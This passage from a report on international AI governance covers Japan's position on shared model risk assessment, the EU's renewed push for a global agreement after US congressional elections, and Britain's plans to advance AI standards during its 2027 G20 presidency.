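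Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but said that countries could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Under this approach, governments could share vocabulary and methods, and each could still refuse a common text.

Political conditions changed a little in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November cites a Financial Times report that the EU has since renewed its push for a global agreement. Von der Leyen sees working with Congress as a chance to discuss the subject, though she expects it to take time. Congress could strengthen the US centre, but the president would still conduct foreign policy and could refuse to join an international body.

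Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham intends to use it to advance international standards for AI. Støre had already said that the presidency would be a good opportunity to pursue his own initiative. Britain may therefore lead the next negotiations on common standards, even though it was not among the first signatories of either declaration.
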